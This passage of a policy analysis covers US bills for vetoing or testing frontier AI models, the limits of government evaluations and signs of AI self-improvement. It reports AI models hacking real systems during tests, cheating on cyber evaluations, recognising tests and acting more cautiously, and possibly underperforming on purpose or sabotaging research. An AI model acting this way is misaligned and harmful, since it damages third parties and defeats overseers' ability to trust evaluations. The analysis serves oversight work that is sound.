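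Orders have two stages, provisional and final. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary can issue it before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. Ordinarily, the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger leaves no time, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain that decision in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the developer the chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a full written finding with its factual basis and main reasons.

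Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Petrel's developer on 28 April, three days before the planned launch, and the developer asks for a hearing on 1 May.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | The provisional order takes effect | It binds the developer as soon as the Secretary serves it |
| 1 May | The developer applies for a hearing; the order must reach Congress by this date | Ten days to apply; three days to notify Congress |
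| 31 May | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide | 30 days from the application |
| 5 June | The Secretary issues a final order | Due within seven days of the decision, and never later than day 45 |
| 3 September | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days, with a new finding for each renewal |

The deadlines initially favour the developer. If the Secretary had not decided the hearing by 12 June, the 45th day, the provisional order would lapse. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, which requires a provisional order still in force, and could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. Understaffing would therefore free Petrel from the order, whereas it would keep Petrel off the market under a rule that holds models until testers finish. Once a final order is issued, the government has the advantage, because the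 bill does not limit how many times the order can be renewed.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't say how much evidence is adequate, and it lets the Secretary, who issued the order, appoint the officer who first reviews it. The developer can see everything the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material, although the bill allows a classified annex in the reports to Congress. A Secretary might therefore hesitate to base an order on intelligence that the developer could then read.

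No court may suspend a provisional order before a final order is issued, unless the developer claims the law itself is unconstitutional. Petrel's developer could not bring an ordinary challenge until 5 June, more than five weeks after the ban began. It would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The ban would remain in force unless the judge suspended it. The court could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge reviews whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, rather than deciding afresh whether Petrel is dangerous.

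A developer can also get an order lifted without going to court. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer has met those conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to rescind within 14 days. The Secretary must also publish final orders and the reasons for lifting them, with some redactions. This would help other developers, because after Fable 5 nobody outside the government and Anthropic could tell what had changed. However, the publication requirement does not cover provisional orders, so a dispute that ended within 45 days might leave little public record.

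Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. If the developer released Petrel on 1 May and kept it on sale through 31 May, the violation could cost $310 million. A company with billions in revenue might afford that, but its executives would worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs others to break it.

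A developer could not escape an order by relabelling the model. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order covers versions that the developer makes by further training the model or merging it with another, and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It also binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helps the developer evade it. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

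The weakest part of the scheme is how the Secretary would get evidence. The Secretary must justify an order, but the bill doesn't mention CAISI and gives no federal tester a right to examine a model before release. Information would come from developers' own reports, incident reports, voluntary tests and the licensed auditors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Those auditors would only cover very large developers. If a smaller company were training the most dangerous model in the country, the Secretary might have to rely on the company's own account or on a tip. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for such assessments, and it sets no deadline for publishing them.

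The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official. Sexton's worry about White House interference in CAISI's decisions therefore applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because a cabinet member makes the decision alone.

### One federal route for imminent risks

Section 8, which contains the emergency power, would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to Section 8. A restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have a court declare it unenforceable.

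The Fable 5 directive rested on export controls. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, and officials had acted because they feared an imminent catastrophe, the clause would have required them to use an emergency order. They would have had to state the basis for the order, describe any possible fix, give Anthropic a hearing and set an end date. Without those steps, Anthropic could have ignored the directive or gone to court.

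But the clause covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls if they said they were restricting a model to keep a useful technology from a foreign rival, or because of a danger that was serious but not imminent. The bill tries to limit this by covering any action that rests "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so a judge could question the official explanation. But an administration's motives are hard to prove, especially when it has said little in public. Somewhat perversely, an official who claimed less danger might face fewer procedural limits.

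The definition of imminence would make it hard for an administration to have both broad emergency powers and wide freedom to use export controls and other powers. If the government persuaded a court to read the definition broadly, the Secretary could issue emergency orders more easily, but more federal actions would also have to go through Section 8. A narrow reading would exempt more of those actions but make emergency orders harder to obtain.

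The clause would be harder to apply to informal pressure. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, apparently without any order. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include a request from the White House. But a request is already unenforceable, so declaring it unenforceable would change little. To challenge it, OpenAI would also have to sue a government whose goodwill it needs.

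Putting the decision in one office also has a drawback. If intelligence officials were convinced that Petrel was about to cause a disaster and the Secretary of Commerce disagreed, no other agency could restrict the model on that ground, and the president could do so only through the Secretary. Supporters of a strong veto may see that as a dangerous gap, but the same rule would prevent several agencies from making conflicting demands on one developer.

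### Orders to fix a problem

The July bill gives officials few ways to act on a bad audit when there is no emergency. Suppose a licensed auditor concludes that Petrel's safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is near. The developer must describe its response, and the public can read a redacted report. If the response is poor, the Under Secretary can ask for another assessment. But officials have no clear way to make the company repair the safeguards unless it has also broken its own framework or a minimum requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a government that can see a lot but "still only act on large events".

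Trahan's revisions of 19 November address this by letting officials order specific corrections, which is the milder kind of veto. For Petrel, an official could require stronger identity checks on anyone using the hacking functions without taking the whole model off the market. This power would also make the audits more valuable, because officials could turn an auditor's recommendation into a legal requirement.

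Targeted News Service carried the opening of Trahan's announcement, which introduced a section-by-section summary and promised the full bill text later. The bill's effect will depend heavily on when it lets officials order a correction. The new power adds little if they can use it only when a catastrophe is imminent, since an emergency order can already be partial and conditional on safeguards. If an auditor's finding of inadequate safeguards is enough, officials could intervene much earlier and more often, but they would also need the technical skill to choose the right correction. If they ordered a company to add a weak filter, the danger could remain and the company could cite the order as an official endorsement.

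### Private auditors or federal testers?

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which relied even more on auditors. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI would license private auditors, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The auditor would check whether the company complied with its framework and whether the framework was adequate. In July the sponsors limited the adequacy check to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue, measured over three years.

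The draft would also have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, plus fees. CAISI could have paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale. It would have evaluated AI systems and written voluntary guidelines, but the summary lists no duty for developers to submit their models. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation could have claimed reinstatement and double back pay. The July bill omits all these provisions and adds the emergency order.

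The June draft had no such power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill partly answers that complaint by giving the government stronger powers to respond to dangers, but it provides a weaker institution for detecting them. CAISI could keep testing models under its voluntary agreements, but a future bill could fill the gap more reliably by combining the June draft's funding with a duty to submit models.

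Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make that duty central to the law. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, federal testers would attack each model with techniques at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expect from real users. Where feasible, they would add independent assessments and blind evaluations to make the results more reliable. The developer would receive a formal risk report, and the department would develop containment protocols.

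Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the test by giving its model away. The fine for deploying without complying would start at $1 million a day, whereas most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry a maximum fine of that amount.

The ban applies only to a failure to take part, so officials who wanted to act on a bad result would need some other power, such as export controls. Combining the Senate bill's test with the House bill's emergency order would give the Secretary better evidence and a way to act on the testers' warnings. It would also concentrate more power in the executive branch than either bill does alone, and the Energy and Commerce departments would need rules for working together.

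Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to do the testing itself. According to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argued at a hearing that the national laboratories and federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security must take the lead. Her argument is strongest for weapons, because a private auditor may not recognise a dangerous answer and cannot ask to see the classified research that would explain it. It is weaker for a company's internal controls, which an experienced auditor can check without classified information.

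On 7 October Cantwell announced a framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A week later Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. Their letter asked agencies to test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape from a test environment, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The July incidents had made escape attempts an obvious thing to test for, and tests designed only around how customers might use a released model could miss them.

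### The Senate's argument over early access and blocking

Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models 45 days before release. Trump's June order allows officials up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. Under the senators' bill, the board would get access to Petrel by 17 March for a launch on 1 May. The company finished training on 1 March, so it would have about two weeks to prepare.

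For a company in more of a hurry, the access period could briefly delay release even if the board had no power to object. If the board had to receive the finished model, Petrel could not go on sale before 15 April, however safe it was. That delay is short compared with the time it takes to train a frontier model, but it would matter to a developer whose rival was about to launch. The delay would also depend on the definition of a finished model, because developers often keep adjusting a system and its safeguards until the last days before release.

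Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on 29 September by objecting when its sponsors asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. A single senator can block such a request, so the objection shows little about how many senators support early access. The sponsors can still try the ordinary route through a committee, which could be Cruz's own.

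Cruz does not reject every federal restraint on AI models. He has also been in talks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about a duty of care and a power to block. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If the developer released Petrel despite the April warning and hospitals suffered, a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have done the same. A power to block would let the government act before the harm occurred.

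A duty of care works best when victims can identify the cause of their losses and the company has enough money to pay. It also lets developers find better precautions than officials would choose. A power to block is more useful when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. The difficult details are the ones the FRONTIER Act had to settle, including who decides, how long a block lasts and whether a company that follows the rules can still be sued.

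Other proposals are less developed or have a different aim. A SAFE AI Act appeared in outline in November. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act and the ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar concern systems that could improve themselves or escape human control.

### Where the bills stand before January 2027

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and listed no further action by early September. Subramanyam had hoped for a markup that month, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. In mid-September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for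 House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Two months later, Trahan was still revising the text.

*Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Democrats will take over the majority in January, following the November elections, and that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, hopes they will set safety standards for AI. The coalition's support for standards doesn't mean that it would accept a veto, but it suggests that the coming dispute will be more about the form of federal regulation than about whether to have any.

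House Democrats said in early December that they planned to investigate AI companies and seek new rules after models had hacked on their own during tests. Republicans answered that the government was failing to enforce existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The Republican objection is somewhat persuasive against bills that mainly create new reporting duties, since unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. It is weaker against testing or emergency powers, because officials currently have no clear legal right to examine a model before release and no orderly way to suspend one.

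The House Homeland Security Committee is due to hold another hearing, *Not If, But When*, on 10 December to discuss frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The listed witnesses are from two cybersecurity companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, with none from a frontier developer.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce their proposals, and could combine provisions that are now in separate bills. Any bill that passes will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In June he signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing of the kind that the strongest proposals would resemble.

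## Can evaluators judge a model well enough to decide its release?

Whatever law Congress passes, someone will have to tell dangerous models from acceptable ones. Evaluators can often show that a model can do something dangerous. They have much more trouble showing that it can't, or estimating how much harm it would cause if a company released it with its safeguards on. Officials can publish an uncertain finding and explain their doubts, but they must still either allow the release or block it.

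### How a government evaluation runs

Testers usually want both the version of a model that the company plans to sell and a version with few or no safeguards. Suppose they received only the planned commercial version of Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, and it refused every request to hack. They could not tell whether Petrel lacked the skill or would use it in response to a better-worded request.

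The simplest tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack in stages. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI. Testers can use the step count to see that models are getting close before any of them succeeds.

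Some tests examine what a model does without instructions. In September the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Evaluators have to test biological risks indirectly, because it would be irresponsible to let people try to make a pathogen with a model's help. For example, the institute has tested whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information.

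A low score may only mean that the testers stopped the test too early. Evaluators normally cap the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. High scores can also mislead, because a model may cheat by reaching the goal without using the skill the test was meant to measure. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Experts therefore have to read the record of what the model did, which can be very long, before they can interpret the score.

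Evaluations seldom produce a simple pass or fail. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, they concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. That helps a government judge how far ahead American companies are, but it doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 should be released. Companies' own ratings come closer to a decision. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before launching Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. An official with a veto would have to decide whether that uncertainty was enough to stop a launch.

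Outsiders may also be unable to check a verdict. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but a rival company or a judge reading the published version could not test the reasoning. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer under an emergency order see all the evidence, but that might expose a secret test.

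### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weakness planted by the designers for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network with an expert-reviewed security design.

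The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no further guidance.

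GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

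The conditions of the test differed from a real attack in ways that push the estimate of danger in both directions.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the estimate of danger |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Too high for ordinary public users |
| Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack | Too high for companies with a good security team |
| AISI turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation | Too high for networks that use it |
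| A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones | Too high |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear, since real networks have other defences and other weaknesses |
| The models had no human help and a limited budget | Too low for a skilled attacker who uses the model as a tool |

The setup error matters most for interpreting the perfect record, because the models skipped part of the defence the range was supposed to test. They still had to get through the hardened systems behind it, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. The result is good evidence of a large jump in capability, but it doesn't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

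GPT-6 Astra had more mixed results in another outside test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports on the model's attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the "Elite" challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 percent of the easy, medium and hard challenges. Irregular's results are compatible with AISI's, since Irregular tested the discovery of flaws in particular products and AISI tested a campaign against a whole network. But a regulator would have blocked Astra if its threshold for blocking a model was defeating AISI's range, and allowed its release if the threshold was solving an Elite challenge.

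### What it means for a release with safeguards on

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The results show what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards. To estimate the danger of a release, a government would also need to know how often attackers defeat them, how quickly the company would notice, and how much an attacker could do before then.

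OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 percent, about a fifth of the older model's 41 percent. But Astra can also do much more damage when the safeguards fail, so its higher refusal rate doesn't establish that releasing it is safer overall.

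An attacker can also try more than once. If each of 20 differently worded requests had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 83 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can respond to them. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks at more of their activity. A break-in like Zero Energy also takes hours, during which the safeguards would have to keep failing and the monitoring would have many chances to catch it. A refusal rate is therefore a good measure of how safeguards handle short requests, but not of how they would handle a 15-hour attack.

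Tests of safeguards go out of date faster than tests of capability, because someone may find a new way around the safeguards the day after testing ends. In February the AI Security Institute described an automated method that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, but this cannot cover attacks that nobody has found yet.

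If a developer publishes a model's weights, the safeguards matter only if they survive changes by other people. AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. When safeguards can be undone, a test without them may be a better guide to the danger of release than a test with them. The same is true for a stolen model, or one that a developer's staff use internally with the safeguards off.

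### Why a good result is hard to trust

The Zero Energy result showed a dangerous capability, which is easier to establish than the absence of one. Twelve successes show that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail all 12 runs about 28 percent of the time. With that model, at $168 a run, a criminal could make ten attempts for less than $1,700 and would expect one of them to work.

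Testers can reduce this uncertainty with more runs and more computing, but they have to allow plenty of both. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, at least half of the 12 successes would have been recorded as failures.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. If a model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, a favourable result may not carry over to ordinary use. In October AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in a replay of one of its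 tests, but more often said that they were being tested. That makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside tests.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, an unfavourable result can also be misleading, since the model may attack a target only because it believes the target is imaginary. A harmful action during a test still proves that the model is capable of it.

Evaluators can check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions from METR also increased METR's confidence in the results, so part of the assurance came from the company under review. A law could make such answers more reliable by penalising false ones, but the answers would not help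 if the developer was mistaken about the model.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had to add tasks that take people much longer and open-ended tasks that need human judges. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. People can still judge such work, but more slowly than a program can check whether code runs.

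Long tasks are expensive because evaluators need to know how long people take to do them. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before anyone tested a model. With fewer tasks, the estimates become very rough. METR (2026) warned in January that its figures are not precise, citing its existing estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. It had estimated that the model had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law had set a limit of eight hours, the testers could not have said whether the model exceeded it.

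Zero Energy has a related problem because two models now have a perfect record on it. AISI can still compare later models by speed and cost, but it will need a harder range to measure how much more they can do.

### What mistakes would cost

The same test may be good enough for a warning but not for a veto. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government tests 20 models, two of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the test is right about most models, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The test also misses an average of 0.4 dangerous models, or two for every 100 models tested.

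Under a disclosure law, the developers of the 1.8 safe models would have to publish a mistaken warning. They could add their own evidence, ask for another test and keep selling in the meantime. The warning would still do damage, and customers might start to ignore warnings that were wrong half the time. Under a veto, the 1.8 safe models would stay off the market during the months when a developer earns most of its money from them. The 0.4 dangerous models would go on sale with apparent government approval, which might make buyers less careful than if nobody had tested them.

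A second test raises or lowers these numbers, depending on how the government combines the results. The table assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and errs independently of it.

| When the government flags a model | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails the only test | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| It fails both tests | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
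| It fails either test | 1.92 | 3.42 | 0.08 |

If a model is blocked only when it fails both tests, nearly nine in ten flagged models are dangerous, and the government needs to run the second test only on the three or four models that failed the first. But this rule misses almost twice as many dangerous models as a single test does. If failing either test is enough to block a model, hardly any dangerous models get through, but more than three safe ones are blocked.

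The better rule for a veto depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with using a single test, blocking any model that fails either of two tests catches another 0.32 dangerous models and wrongly blocks another 1.62 safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The ratio may be far above five for a model that could help start an epidemic, but below five for one that could expose customer data, in which case the government should block only after two failures. A law could also combine the two rules by requiring a public warning after one failure and blocking release after two.

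Assuming that the tests are independent is optimistic, because a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise another like it, and both will then miss the same danger. In the example, passing a single test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. If dangerous models behaved well enough during the test that it caught only 40 percent of them, the chance after a pass would be about 7 percent, and the government would have learned little. A useful second test would therefore work differently from the first, for instance by having people examine the model's reasoning instead of giving it another simulated network to attack.

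Nobody knows the real error rates of frontier model evaluations. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, evaluators would need to run it on many models already known to be dangerous, and few have been confirmed. Lawmakers can use the illustration to help choose between rules, but not to judge whether today's tests are accurate enough.

### When the test reaches the real world

Testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. In the most serious case, the July attack on Hugging Face, experimental models exposed customer data before the public could use any of them. Anthropic's September review found that its models had been told they were in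 a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

Government testers had an accident too, when agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and on 1 October described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI is among the world's most experienced government testers, so a new American programme that had to test every frontier model on a deadline could expect accidents of its own, particularly since testers often ask for models with their safeguards removed.

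Better isolation reduces this danger but makes the tests less realistic. Cutting off internet access stops a model from attacking a stranger's computer, but it also prevents evaluators from seeing how the model would behave with the access customers will give it, and may help the model recognise the test. A law that requires developers to hand over unguarded models should therefore set security standards for the government's laboratory, require constant monitoring of the tests, and make officials report their accidents as promptly as companies must.

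The incidents also weaken the case for tying the first evaluation to public release. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards include an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. This check comes earlier than those in most of the government proposals, although the company runs it and judges the result. An earlier check would not make the evaluation safe, since some testing has to happen before anyone can decide whether to block the model.

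### Does CAISI have the capacity?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after its first agreements with companies. That total includes models that were already public, and an evaluation can mean anything from a standard set of questions to months of work on a new cyber range. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether CAISI is ready for a compulsory programme, though it might already be close to the number of tests one would need.

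OpenAI released four models or previews between June and November. If five developers kept up that pace, CAISI would face about 40 releases a year. Its reported $15 million budget would provide $375,000 per release, including salaries, buildings and test development. The $100 million a year in the House discussion draft would provide $2.5 million per release. A law that covered only major new models would leave more money for each one, but some improvements would be released untested.

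Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million, more than five times CAISI's at recent exchange rates, and over 100 technical staff. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, well below 40 a year. The comparison is imperfect because the institute also researches how to make models safer, but it suggests that CAISI could not examine every release thoroughly on its present budget. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. They would have to cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, and few could work in more than one of these fields.

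The cost of running the models is a smaller obstacle. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. But AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It then tested a pre-release version of the model for only four days, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the public learned the result on 1 December. A government that started building the range when it received the model would have had to delay the launch until spring. CAISI therefore needs permanent staff who prepare tests before they know which models they will test.

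Sharing tests with Britain would help. CAISI and its British counterpart have worked together since 2024, and one well-built test range can be used on every developer's models until they can all defeat it. Classified work is harder to share. If CAISI lacked enough of the classified computers that OpenAI wants it to have, the most sensitive biological and nuclear tests would be delayed. Adding general-purpose computers would not shorten the delay, because a developer's ordinary servers can run the model but cannot hold the secret material that testers need to judge its answers.

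## Which signs that AI is improving itself could trigger a review?

Even with enough staff and computers, CAISI would miss much of recursive self-improvement (RSI) if it tested models only before public release, because RSI runs on models that companies use internally, some of which may never be released. Several proposals would therefore have officials track how much AI contributes to AI research. Most would only gather information. The one bill that would ban models for speeding up AI research is worded so broadly that it may cover models already in use.

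### How AI speeds up AI research

To improve a model, researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment and analyse the results. A model that does part of this work can speed up the development of its successor, which may then do more of the work or do it better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic".

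Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating when AI helps build its successors. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model makes the next round of research 25 percent faster. The next three models would take about 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. But if the easy ideas run out and each improvement takes 25 percent more research than the last, every model will still take 12 months. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger, and a shortage of computers for running experiments could also slow progress. In July 2026 METR discussed a new paper that models whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

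Faster research would bring forward both the benefits and the dangers of AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because it is harder to tell whether a model has become safer than whether it has become more skilled. Companies may also employ fewer people who understand the work well enough to catch mistakes. But AI agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to check than a person's, and researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight.

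Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, could spend the two months before its planned release helping write its successor's training code. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that tests triggered by deployment may not show governments enough about how capabilities change over time.

### What officials could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Some track how much research AI does, and others track the pace of progress or the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much human oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

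| Measure | What it could show | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | How much of the work models could do alone | Developers and outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and the answers may leak into training data |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Whoever runs the trial | The result depends on which people and tasks the organisers choose |
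| Drills in which a model tries to sabotage research on instruction | How often the company's oversight catches it | The developer | A model might act differently if it chose sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for deceptive or disobedient behaviour | How much supervision a model needs | Developers and outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
| Fall in the computing needed for a given score | The pace of progress | Developers, though outsiders can estimate it | The figure does not separate AI's contribution from other causes |
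| Staff surveys | How much faster employees think AI makes them | The developer | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | The developer | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | The developer | Software misses mental effort and time spent thinking away from a screen |
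| Defects in AI-produced work | Whether errors get past review | The developer | Companies define defects and reviews differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | The developer | The count leaves out attempts that nobody detects |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people are doing the work | The developer, though outsiders can estimate headcount | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last human task |
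| Division of computing between activities | A shift towards running AI agents internally | The developer, though outsiders can make rough estimates | Customer demand also changes the division |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The developer | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much freedom the company gives its agents | The developer | Managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them |

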